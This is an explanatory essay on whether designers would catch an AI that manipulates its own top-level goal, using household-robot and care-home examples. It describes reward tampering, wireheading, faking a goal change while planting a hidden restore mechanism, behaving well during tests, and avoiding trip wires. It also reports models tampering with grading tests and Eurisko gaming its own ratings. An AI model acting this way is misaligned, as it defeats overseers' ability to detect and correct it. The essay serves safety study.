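# Would designers catch an AI that manipulates its own top-level goals?

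## What manipulating a top-level goal means

An AI system's *top-level goal* is the objective that its other aims serve. A cleaning robot, for example, recharges its battery and learns where the stairs are because both help it clean. It cleans because of its top-level goal, which may be a rule its designers wrote or a tendency it acquired in training. *Goal manipulation* is any act by which a system changes its top-level goal, or the signal or concepts that define it, so that the goal becomes easier to satisfy or turns into a different one.

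AI safety researchers disagree about how reliably designers would catch an AI that manipulates its own top-level goal. Some think that such a system would stop doing its job, so its designers would notice and fix the problem during development. Others think that the tests designers can safely run on a weak system may not reveal what a stronger version will do. Researchers also use half a dozen overlapping names for this fault, and an example helps to keep them apart.

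A hypothetical household robot has the job of keeping a living room clean. Its designers cannot give it their idea of cleanliness directly, so they give it a camera and a small program that scores each picture, 1 for a spotless room and 0 for a mess, and train it to raise the score. The example is based on an office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). If that robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

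### From an intention to a goal

The system here is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system actually receives. The observed reward depends on a program that computes it, sensors that feed the program, and often a channel through which a user can correct the program. For the robot, these are the scoring program, the camera and, say, a button in the owner's phone app that marks a room as still dirty. Any of them can fail to reflect what the owner wants.

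What a trained system pursues can also differ from the reward. Training strengthens whatever internal tendencies produced reward, and those tendencies need not copy the scoring rule. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, contrasts two kinds of system. One has an explicit goal and must contain some internal representation of it. The other is more like a mammal and pursues a mix of goals that are implicit in the relative strengths of different rewards.

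Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no separate component that stores a goal. Training first adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, then adjusts the same weights to favour answers that people or other programs rate highly. An engineer cannot open a file and read the model's goal, and the model cannot swap one goal for another by editing a line of code. Written instructions steer the model, but how it responds to them depends on the weights. A language model's top-level goal is therefore a summary of how it behaves across many situations, and that summary may be wrong about situations nobody has tried. The model can still manipulate its goal in the sense used here if it alters the tests that grade its work during training, because the results shape its weights. Researchers have given models this kind of opportunity in experiments, and some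 took it.

### Reward hacking and reward tampering

*Reward hacking* is the broad term. It means earning high reward by a route the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal footing. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, written π, and call the total reward that a policy can expect J(π). A stand-in reward is hackable with respect to the true one if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

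J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of behaviour raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. The example is also a household robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen that the owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 even though it leaves the owner twice as well off. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete reward can be harmless. In general, though, if every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training.

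That theorem concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists, and training may never find one. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. For practical evidence, they cite experiments in which other researchers built stand-in rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. They also describe a pattern in which the true and stand-in rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the stand-in keeps rising. Four years later, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as an everyday engineering nuisance. One of its examples is a robot that triggers a sensor without completing the task. Anyone who watches only the training reward will mistake a hack for success, so the book advises logging real task metrics separately.

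*Reward tampering* is a kind of reward hacking in which the system interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward. Everitt and colleagues classify it by which part of that process the system interferes with. The household robot could overwrite the scoring program so that it always returns 1. It could corrupt the feedback that trains the program, for instance by avoiding the owner so that the owner never presses the "still dirty" button. Or it could falsify the program's input by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens.

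*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a compact notation for what all of these do. Let ř be the reward an honest judge would give for the real state of the room. The robot receives r = d(ř), where d describes any change to the signal along the way. A working camera leaves ř unchanged, so d(ř) = ř. When the photograph is in place, d returns 1 for every ř, so the robot's score no longer depends on the room.

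A robot that instead throws a sheet over the mess is reward hacking without tampering, because the camera and the program still work and the picture shows what is in front of the lens. Skalse and colleagues note that the distinction is less sharp than this example suggests, because a reward function could in principle take account of tampering and forbid it. Everitt and colleagues similarly concede that whether an act counts as tampering depends on conditions the designers assumed would hold, often without stating them. For example, a robot also changes what its camera sees when it turns its head, but nobody objects to that.

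### Wireheading and its two forms

*Wireheading* is goal manipulation in which a system secures its reward, or its sense of success, directly instead of doing the task. The word comes from a 1969 science-fiction story, and the idea comes from experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in the reward area of rats' brains. In his 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, and lost interest in food and water until they died. The robot with a photograph over its lens is wireheading. But the term also covers manipulation of parts of a system far from any reward channel, and Herd and colleagues try to sort out these cases.

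Herd and colleagues use *motivation hacking* to mean an agent deliberately editing the mechanism that assigns value to its actions. A household robot able to rewrite its own software might switch from valuing a clean room to valuing a full battery, and then sit on its charging dock. In *representation hacking*, the agent keeps its goal but changes its picture of the world so that the goal appears fulfilled. The robot might expand its category of "furniture" to include socks on the floor, or simulate the living room and clean the simulation. Their own example is an agent that values fluffy bunnies and finds it easier to simulate them than to look after the habitat of real ones.

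Both differ from what they call drift, in which ordinary learning, rather than a deliberate act, changes an agent's preferences or its reading of a concept. For example, a robot that learns about bacteria may come to treat every surface as filthy. Drift falls outside the definition of manipulation, but an owner who finds the robot scrubbing the same table again and again could hardly tell whether drift or manipulation was the cause.

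Why would a system do any of this? Much depends on how it compares plans. Everitt and Hutter set two designs side by side. Write B(s | a) for the agent's estimate of how likely action a is to lead to state s, and B(r | s) for its estimate of how likely that state is to deliver reward r. A reward-maximising agent picks the action with the highest

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r,

summed over states and rewards. An agent with a utility function u, a rule that scores states of the world themselves, picks the action with the highest

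V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s).

The reward-maximiser predicts that the photograph will keep r at 1 permanently, so it rates the plan highly. The utility agent predicts a dirty room with a photograph in front of the lens, scores that state by its present standard, and rejects the plan. Yampolskiy reports a consensus among researchers at the time that sufficiently advanced machines would reason like the utility agent and leave their own goals alone.

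He did not share it. He argues that an agent that predicted the effects of changing itself with 99% accuracy would still get one self-modification in a hundred wrong, and that a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go astray almost at once. The arithmetic looks shaky, because hardly any of those decisions would concern self-modification, and a cautious agent could decline the doubtful changes. Herd and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. Working out the full consequences of every act and line of thought takes far more computation than following a learned hunch about what tends to be rewarding, so a capable agent will probably rely on hunches somewhere, and a hunch can favour "a new, easy source of pleasure". They also find that the remedies conflict. Hard-wired goals protect against motivation hacking but are vulnerable to drift in the concepts that define them.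 Goals that spread by association, as human goals do, resist that drift but are easier to hack.

Everitt and Hutter's running example, a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, shows why early detection is in dispute. An agent receives a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. This is enough to make a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors to report the maximum reward. The reward scheme is the same in both cases, and only the agent's ability has grown.

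### Changing a goal for advantage

A system might also rewrite its objective as a bargaining move. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions under which to expect this. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the paper's term for a machine with general reasoning ability. The system must expect that adopting a new objective will serve its old one better. It must care how others will treat it. And others must be able to observe its objective at least partly, because they can't respond to a change they can't see.

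Suppose the household robot can predict that its owner is about to return it to the shop because its vacuuming has woken them too often. It couldn't clean the living room if it were returned, so it rewrites its objective to give real weight to the owner's sleep, and makes the new objective easy to inspect. Over the years, the living room is clean on more days than it would otherwise have been, so the change serves even the robot's original objective.

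This is the only form of goal manipulation that is meant to be seen, so it should be the easiest to catch. But Miller and colleagues point out that a system gains most if others believe in a change it never made. Failing that, it might plant a hidden mechanism that later restores the old goal. This worry resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while weak and turns on its makers once their opposition no longer matters.

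Miller and colleagues also dispute whether wireheading is a change of goal. An agent that judges every change by its present goal would not swap that goal for an easy one. So if a machine does seize the counter that records its success, they conclude that people had misjudged its goal, which was always to maximise the number in the counter, with the task as a means. Herd and colleagues would say the same machine had hacked its motivations. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a designer would look for. If the goal changed, monitoring might have recorded the change. But if the machine was always trying to maximise the number, it only found a shorter way to do so, and a record of its goals would show no event. No one can read a language model's goal before or after, so it is hard to see how anyone would determine which account is right for such a model.

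### Goals that were wrong from the start

Two other faults produce similar trouble without any manipulation. First, the designers may specify the wrong objective. If the score ignores dirt under the sofa because the camera cannot see it, the robot sweeps dirt there. Second, the system may learn the wrong thing from a sound objective. If the designers trained the robot only in rooms with pale floors, it may have learned to make floors pale, and in a new house it throws out a dark rug. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish an objective that leads to harm even with perfect learning from a correct one that goes wrong because of poor data or an inadequate model.

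All of these faults can stay hidden for the same reason. In the training rooms, the faulty robot and the sound robot behave identically, because a clean room, a high score and a pale floor always occur together there. Their behavior differs when a new option or setting appears, such as a sofa with a gap beneath it or a roll of tape within reach. To find the fault early, a designer has to hope that such a situation comes up early.

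### Noticing, diagnosing, correcting

For the designers to catch the manipulation, somebody has to *notice* that the behaviour is off, *diagnose* the cause and *correct* it. The owner of the robot with the taped lens notices on walking into the room, but an engineer who reads the scores from an office sees only a week of perfect scores. A filthy room with a perfect score isn't enough to diagnose the cause, because it fits both a photograph on the lens and a bug in the scoring program. Correcting the cause takes more than a guard over the lens, which stops the photograph but leaves in place whatever made the robot try for the score by any available route.

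Yampolskiy's survey describes a real case of this. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, could modify its own rules and goals as it searched for interesting discoveries. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Lenat could easily see that the machine was idle, and he traced the cause. Another time, Eurisko produced a rule that only found highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. A rule like this is harder to spot because it looks like one of the best parts of the system. To remedy these problems, Lenat kept the code for the reward function separate from the code that the program could change.

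Neither Yampolskiy nor Herd and colleagues state that designers would notice goal manipulation. Herd and colleagues discuss prevention by design, and conclude that preventing motivation hacking seems possible in principle but "may turn out to be prohibitively difficult in practice". The passage closest to the question gives some support to the view that designers would miss it. It describes an agent that makes people happy in conventional ways "and so seems benevolent", but that may, as its understanding grows, come to see forcibly dosing them with heroin as a better means.

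Yampolskiy comes nearer to the optimistic assumption in scattered remarks. He observes that there would be no reason to invest in producing machines that obtained their reward directly and did nothing useful, which assumes that investors could tell. He expects a hidden or hard-wired reward function to work for early-stage agents below human level, but to backfire in superintelligent ones, which might break the protection or influence the designers. He also warns that trying to take accumulated reward away from a system could provoke "a dangerous defensive reaction", which would make correction difficult even after designers had noticed and diagnosed the problem. He calls it important to be able to detect changes in an agent's reward function, whether made by an outsider or the agent itself, which suggests he doesn't think such changes would be obvious. He proposes behavioural profiling as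 a possible method, citing work that includes research on recognising bots in online games.

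## The case that designers would notice and fix it

Lenat found Eurisko idle in the morning, worked out why, and repaired it. People who expect designers to catch goal manipulation think most cases will be found and fixed in much the same way. The fault may still occur, perhaps often, as long as someone finds it while they can still switch the system off and change it. Their arguments come mostly from wider debates about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, and some of the best come from researchers who remain worried.

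### A system that satisfies itself stops working

A system that wireheads stops doing the job people keep it for. A household robot that covers its lens with a photograph of a clean floor, for example, leaves the real floor dirty, and a manufacturer whose robots all did this would have nothing to sell. The more complete the wireheading, the more obvious the failure, because an agent that has fully secured its reward has no reason left to do any of its job.

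Amodei and colleagues give the example of a system that places online advertisements. It may show popular ads in larger type, which brings them more clicks, so the system counts them as even more popular and enlarges them again. An ad that was briefly lucky can end up permanently dominant. Engineers can detect such an obviously broken loop in testing, or replace the system when its results turn bad, and the company loses some revenue in the meantime. But Amodei and colleagues were writing in 2016 about what they called relatively simple systems, and they add that reward hacking often goes undetected when it happens inside a larger system.

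The argument is strongest when the AI fails completely. A robot that sweeps a little dirt under the sofa still does most of its job, and its owner may be happy with it for years. A robot can also have the fault and still be useful. If it collects reward only while it is switched on, and its owner keeps it on only while the floor is clean, it has a reason to clean the floor even if its only goal is a high score.

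### Weak systems are bad at hiding

To tamper with its reward and get away with it, a system has to recognize that someone is checking on it, predict which acts that person would object to, judge whether they will notice a particular act, and hold off if they will. A weak system will probably get at least one of these wrong. An early household robot might reach for the tape while an engineer is standing in the doorway, because nothing in its training has connected engineers with losing the tape.

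A weak AI is also easier to fix. The engineer can pick the robot up and switch it off. A program that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to get rid of.

Suppose developers build a long series of systems, each slightly more able than the last. The first systems that try to manipulate their own goals should be bad at it, and should try it at a *safe capability level*, meaning one at which people could still contain and undo the system's worst behaviour. Designers can also try to provoke such attempts in controlled tests, and treat each mild or failed one as a *warning sign* of what a stronger system might do. Developers who keep seeing these attempts would presumably stop building systems that fail in the same way.

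The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a broad version of this view. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) reports him as saying that the dangers will not be sudden and that people will have time to change course. It gives his conclusion in one sentence, without his reasons, so it is evidence of little more than that a respected engineer holds the view. How much time a first warning would leave remains an open question.

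The argument works only if developers build a system that is capable enough to attempt manipulation but not yet capable enough to conceal it. If they skip that stage, or pass through it in a week, they get few or no warning signs. The argument also implies that more capable systems should get caught less often, whether or not their goals have improved. A fall in detected incidents could therefore mean that the repairs worked or that the systems had become better at predicting what engineers would see.

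### Testing before release

Car makers test the brakes before they sell a car, and developers of self-driving software try it in limited settings before they allow it on ordinary roads. There seems to be no reason why the developers of a far more capable AI would do otherwise. This is the *safety test objection* to predictions of catastrophe. Someone who makes it can grant everything Bostrom assumes about how powerful a future machine might be and how badly its goals might differ from ours, and still argue that rigorous trials in a closed environment would expose such a machine, so its makers would not release it.

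The objection is stronger if testers design their tests to detect manipulation. If the faulty household robot reveals its fault only when a roll of tape is within reach, a tester can put the tape there. Amodei and colleagues propose tests of this kind, which they call trip wires. Engineers deliberately leave a weakness that the system could exploit but wouldn't if its values were right. They then monitor the system and stop it at once if it exploits the weakness.

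They also suggest combining several rewards, since a system may find it harder to cheat them all at once. If the robot had a dust sensor in its wheels as well as a camera, the photograph would fool the camera, but the dust sensor would keep reporting dirt. An engineer reading the scores would then see that the two disagreed, which is far more informative than a week of perfect scores. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that some bad behaviour would still fool every sensor at once.

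Bostrom replies that a system with bad goals has as much reason to behave well during a test as one with good goals, since either will do better if its makers release it. Amodei and colleagues similarly concede that a sufficiently capable agent might see through trip wires and avoid them. Critics complain that no test result could count against this reply. But the reply applies only to a system that understands it is being tested and plans around that, and many forms of goal manipulation need no such planning. A robot that tapes over its camera lens because similar acts earned reward last week will do it in the test room too, and a tester who leaves tape on the floor will catch it. So the safety test objection seems to me close to decisive for faults that a system isn't trying to hide.

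### Earning harder work

Testing continues after a company releases a product. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably "in less critical contexts" long before anyone gives it consequential decisions. They are answering a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In their own example, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners shut it down and redesign it, so it never gains control of the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology, not as luck.

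Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence that organisations are this cautious. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, or what will happen to them, such as whether a child will be maltreated. Most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and one major reason is that nobody can anticipate every situation a more complex model will encounter in use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road testing could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. Among four self-driving companies, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, which is plausible, though four companies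 is a small sample.

One objection is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power. Proponents of this view accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for deception, better AI also makes for better detectors, and defenders can examine the inside of a system they suspect. They can also use ordinary precautions from other fields, including continuous monitoring, automatic cut-outs, and the security rule that a program gets access only to what its job requires. Under that rule, the household robot would have no permission to alter its own scoring program.

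Narayanan and Kapoor also report failures that testing missed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. These two cases fit the theory quite well, because the stakes were low and the public found what the testers had not. Health-records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis fits less well. It looked accurate in internal checks, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. People found the fault only after good test results had led hospitals to use the tool for consequential work.

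An AI's record on minor tasks is good evidence of how it will handle major ones only if the tasks have enough in common. If a robot cleans a living room for a year, we learn that it can clean. But if there was never any tape in the living room, we learn very little about what the robot will do in a hospital storeroom full of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view describes the median outcome. They exclude military AI and reject scenarios in which AI ability jumps quickly, and the argument is much weaker without those limits.

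### Could the system find the error itself?

A bolder argument is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goal was wrong. If so, it would matter much less whether its designers were paying attention.

The dispute began in 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected that a powerful machine could satisfy these values without making anyone happy, by manufacturing quintillions of tiny mannequins or covering the galaxy in microscopic smiley faces. He added that the design would appear to work until the machine was powerful enough to do this.

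Hibbard (2003) rejected this in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, arguing that intelligence uses a model of the world to predict long-term effects, and that a good model would connect human happiness with family, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. Babies start out valuing warmth and milk, and as they learn, those values grow into a rich attachment to their mothers. Hibbard wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

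Three years later, in *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. In a June 2006 email, he predicted that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do. Two days later, he complained in another email that Yudkowsky had offered only specific, primitive examples and had not demonstrated a general problem.

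Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, tries to supply the general problem. A computer can easily tell that two pictures differ, by comparing them dot by dot. Deciding which pictures count as smiles is another matter, because that depends on a concept, and the examples don't settle which concept the labeller had in mind. A black-and-white image 256 dots on a side has 65,536 dots, so the number of possible images is N = 2^65,536. A concept sorts each of them into yes or no, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each labelled image halves the number that still fit, which means that after k different images

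2^(N − k)

concepts remain, and k is tiny compared with N. Some of the remaining concepts include microscopic smiley faces and some do not. Which of them the machine adopts depends on how it generalises, and its way of generalising may not match its designers'.

The arithmetic applies equally to telling cats from dogs, which trained programs do very well on new photographs, so it rules out only a guarantee of success. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks using 100 photographs and checked it on another 100, all of which it classified correctly. It then did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. They had tested it properly by the usual standards,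 but the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

### Knowing and wanting

Hibbard's claim about recognition has held up well. Current language models can easily explain why a sheet of smiley stickers is not a happy crowd. But in a note added to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies that he ever expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He says he meant that it would be difficult to get a machine to pursue the right goals.

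Suppose an upgrade gives the household robot an excellent understanding of what its owner means by a clean room, but its designers leave the old scoring program in place. The robot now has two standards of cleanliness, one in its knowledge of the world and one in the program that determines its reward. It can use the first to predict exactly how annoyed its owner will be about the photograph, but the scoring program still returns 1.

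Richard Loosemore, a researcher then at Wells College, thinks this overlooks that any intelligent system would know its reasoning is fallible. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers a scenario in which a machine told to maximise human pleasure decides to put everybody on a dopamine drip. He imagines its programmers pointing out that its reasoning is fallible and that this plan is a perfect example of an error. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Yet an intelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to cut short a search that might have led to a different conclusion. To carry on regardless, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thinks no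 coherent mind could accept it.

Loosemore also proposes that designers include checking code, a separate part of the program that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but warned that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them. He suspects that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the machine has an overriding desire for efficiency, which a designer could just as easily make a low priority. He also observes that working developers routinely add sanity checks to their systems.

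*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, says that he has misread the scenario. The machine need not be certain of anything. It believes its programmers when they protest and understands that they now regard its goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody built it to want what its programmers want.

In Everitt and Hutter's formula for a utility agent, B is the agent's estimate of what will happen and u is its standard for judging the result. A protest is evidence, which changes B, but nothing in the formula allows it to change u. The human-like fallibilities Loosemore lists give the machine excellent reasons to doubt B, but his argument requires it to doubt u.

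A designer could build a machine that does. It would be unsure which standard its makers had intended, and would pick the action with the highest

V(a) = Σ P(u | e) · B(s | a) · u(s),

summed over states and over all the candidate standards, where e is the evidence about what the makers meant. For this machine, an angry programmer is a reason to think that the drip was never the goal. It also has no use for rewiring anyone, since a "yes" that it forced out of a programmer carries no information about what the programmer had intended. Loosemore is right about a machine of this kind, and Yudkowsky is right about a machine that counts the "yes" itself as success.

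But someone has to decide which of the two to build, and has to write or train the rule that turns protests into P(u | e), before a superintelligence exists to help. If the rule is slightly wrong, the machine may later understand the mistake perfectly and still have no reason to fix it. Loosemore predicts that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and rewrite itself to be safe, though the longer essay says only "(probably) safer". An agent that judges changes by its present standard would have good reason to repair its reasoning, but it is hard to see why it would replace the standard itself.

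Loosemore also argues that his opponents are picturing the wrong kind of machine, a logical system with explicitly stated goals. Nobody has built a general-purpose system of that kind. He prefers systems in which huge numbers of small parts reach a decision by satisfying many weak constraints together, and he cites the world's seven billion people as working examples. He expects such systems to avoid absurdly literal behaviour because they take context into account. Today's language models are closer to this description than to the logical one, though they aren't quite what he proposed. Some have still tampered with the tests that grade them when experimenters gave them the chance, so leaving out explicitly stated goals isn't enough to prevent goal manipulation.

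He also makes an argument that doesn't require self-correction. He thinks a machine confused enough to mistake a drip for human happiness would be confused about much else, and so would never have become powerful. This is the argument from uselessness again, and it depends on people seeing the confusion during development.

### The five steps

For any particular fault, the claim that designers would notice and fix it requires five things, and all of them must hold:

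1. The fault is present in the system that the designers test.
2. It shows in something that they could observe.
3. Someone looks, and recognises it as a fault.
4. The correction removes the cause.
5. The correction holds as the system's ability grows.

Even if each of the five steps is likely to hold, it may be less likely that all five do. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 59% chance. For the chain to reach 90%, each step would need about 98%. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

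The expectation that weak systems will fail where designers can see it assumes that these systems already have the fault. A robot too clumsy to handle tape may not have acquired any tendency to use it, in which case even a perfect test would find nothing.

Designers can notice the fault only if it affects something they can observe. Wireheading that stops all useful work does this almost by definition, and trip wires can trigger faults that would otherwise stay dormant. Repeating a test also helps, since one that reveals a fault half the time would reveal it at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. But the attempts are independent only if they miss the fault for different reasons, so five tests in rooms without tape are worth little more than one.

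Whether designers would recognize a manipulated goal depends on people and institutions as much as on the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor compare cars with social media. When a car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about which harms to blame on social media's recommendation algorithms, although millions of people see the results every day. A manipulated goal could cause harm that is easy to trace, as in a car crash, or harm whose cause is disputed, as with social media.

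A correction fixes the problem only if it changes what made the robot use the tape. Suppose the engineer penalises the robot every time she finds tape on the lens. The robot may learn to stop tampering with its reward, or it may learn to avoid leaving tape where she will find it. Either way, the penalties would end, and for a while the problem would appear to be fixed.

Even a correction that works on this year's robot may fail on next year's, which will have stronger arms, better predictions of what the engineer will check, and perhaps a way into the scoring program that nobody has thought of. Giving robots harder jobs gradually protects designers somewhat, because each new job tests the correction again. It protects them less when a company upgrades a robot that already has the harder job.

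## The case that tests on weak systems miss later behaviour

When a company upgrades the household robot, its only test results are from the old version. Yudkowsky thinks this is a problem for an AI that is growing in ability, though it hardly matters for most machines. A car maker who fits a slightly bigger engine, for example, doesn't expect the brakes to start working against the driver. He explains why AI is different in *Context disaster*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety.

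### Drawing from another barrel

Suppose someone draws a thousand balls at random from a very large barrel, and all of them are white. She can be fairly sure that few of the rest are black. If more than 0.3% were black, she would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no black ball in a thousand draws. But this calculation assumes that every draw comes from the same barrel, so she can't use it to learn anything about a second barrel.

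Tests on a weak system sample only that system's behaviour. If a robot cleans a thousand living rooms without going wrong, we can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to go wrong in similar rooms. We can't apply that limit to next year's more capable robot, and testing the old one in another thousand rooms would not help.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this settles the matter. Two barrels can be similar enough that draws from one are good evidence about the other. One could call electrons before and after 1 January 2017 two different barrels, for example, but there is no reason to think their mass changed on that date. The statistical point therefore removes only the guarantee that good behaviour will carry over. To show that it probably won't, someone has to give specific reasons why greater ability would change what a system does.

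A *context change* is a difference in ability, options or setting between testing and later use that makes behaviour in tests an unreliable guide to later behaviour. Yudkowsky asks how surprised we should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if a system that behaved well in development turned out badly afterwards. He says people who expect giving an AI the right goals to be difficult would answer about 1, because they can already foresee several kinds of context change. His argument is about outward behaviour, so only parts of it would apply to the evidence an engineer could get by reading a system's plans from the inside.

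### More options, more problems

In a hypothetical example, a company builds a machine to cheer up the residents of a care home. Its designers can't measure cheerfulness directly, so they give it a camera and a program that counts smiles, and the machine takes whichever action it predicts will produce the highest count. At first it can either tell jokes, which gets 10 smiles a day, or tidy the room, which gets 4. Both are good for the residents. The machine tells jokes in every test.

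Then an upgrade gives the machine a better understanding of its own wiring, so it can feed its counter false images of smiling people. The counter would record 1,000 smiles a day without anyone being happier.

| Action | Smiles counted per day | Value to people | When the machine can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 10 | +5 | Early and later |
| Tidy the room | 4 | +3 | Early and later |
| Feed the counter false images | 1,000 | −1 | Later only |

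The figures for value to people are invented, and 0 represents a machine that nobody ever switched on. The false images are valued slightly below 0 because they are worthless and the machine uses electricity while producing them.

The machine's rule is to take the action with the highest count. The rule selects jokes when it is applied to the first two rows, but it selects false images, which is wireheading, when it is applied to all three. The rule itself never changes. If an engineer had asked the early machine what it would do the next day, the honest answer would have been that it would tell jokes. It had no plan to hide, and it passed all its tests without deceit.

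Arbital has a semi-formal statement of this pattern, which Yudkowsky calls "more options, more problems". Let V be what people truly value, scaled so that 0 is the value of never running the system. Let U be the system's own utility function, which for the care-home machine is the number of smiles counted. Let Π₁ be the set of policies, or ways of acting, that the system can understand and invent early on, and let Π₂ be the wider set it has later. Write π₁ for the policy with the highest expected U that the system has found in Π₁, and π₂ for the one it finds in Π₂. Finally, E_Q1 is an average weighted by what the programmers believe early on, while E_P1 and E_P2 are averages weighted by what the system believes early and later. The pattern occurs when

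E_Q1[V | π₁] > 0

E_P1[V | π₁] > 0

E_P2[V | π₂] < 0.

The programmers expect the early policy to be good for people, and the system predicts the same. Later, the system correctly predicts that its new best policy will be bad for people, but follows it anyway because it is maximising U. For the care-home machine, the three values are +5, +5 and −1.

The statement assumes that human wishes form one consistent V, and that the system behaves consistently enough to have a U. The second assumption is doubtful for a language model, whose goal is at best a summary of how it behaves. But the pattern doesn't depend on that assumption, because any habit that works well with one set of options may work badly with a larger set.

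Designers could test a machine by leaving the cable to the smile counter within reach, like the tape for the household robot, but this would catch only a machine that understands what the cable is for. An early machine that doesn't understand this will ignore the cable and pass, because Π₁ contains only policies the system can already work out for itself.

### Why the new best option would be a bad one

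More options could also make things better, since a cleverer machine might think of funnier jokes. But Yudkowsky describes one reason to expect trouble, which he calls Goodhart's Curse. If U is only an approximation of V, a system that searches for the highest U will tend to find policies for which U overestimates V. The more policies it searches, the larger the overestimate is likely to be for the one it picks. An employer who hires the most impressive of a thousand interviewees has the same problem, because that person probably interviews better than they work.

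That employer may still have hired someone very good. If large errors are no more common than large real gains, a wider search still finds better policies, even if none is quite as good as it looks. The search goes badly wrong when errors can be much larger than any real improvement, and tampering with a signal produces such errors. Ten residents can smile only so often in a day, however good the jokes are, but a stream of false images has no such limit. Goodhart's Curse is therefore a more serious worry for wireheading than for an ordinary flaw in the scoring.

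Another reason is that designers patch the faults they see. Yudkowsky tells a fable about an AI trained to make people smile. At first it can do this only by doing its tasks well. Then it gets control of some simple robots and discovers that tickling makes people smile, and after an incident the programmers change its goal to rule out smiles of that kind. Later it reads Wikipedia and learns that heroin would also make people smile. The patch ruled out one way to get a high score without removing the AI's tendency to look for others.

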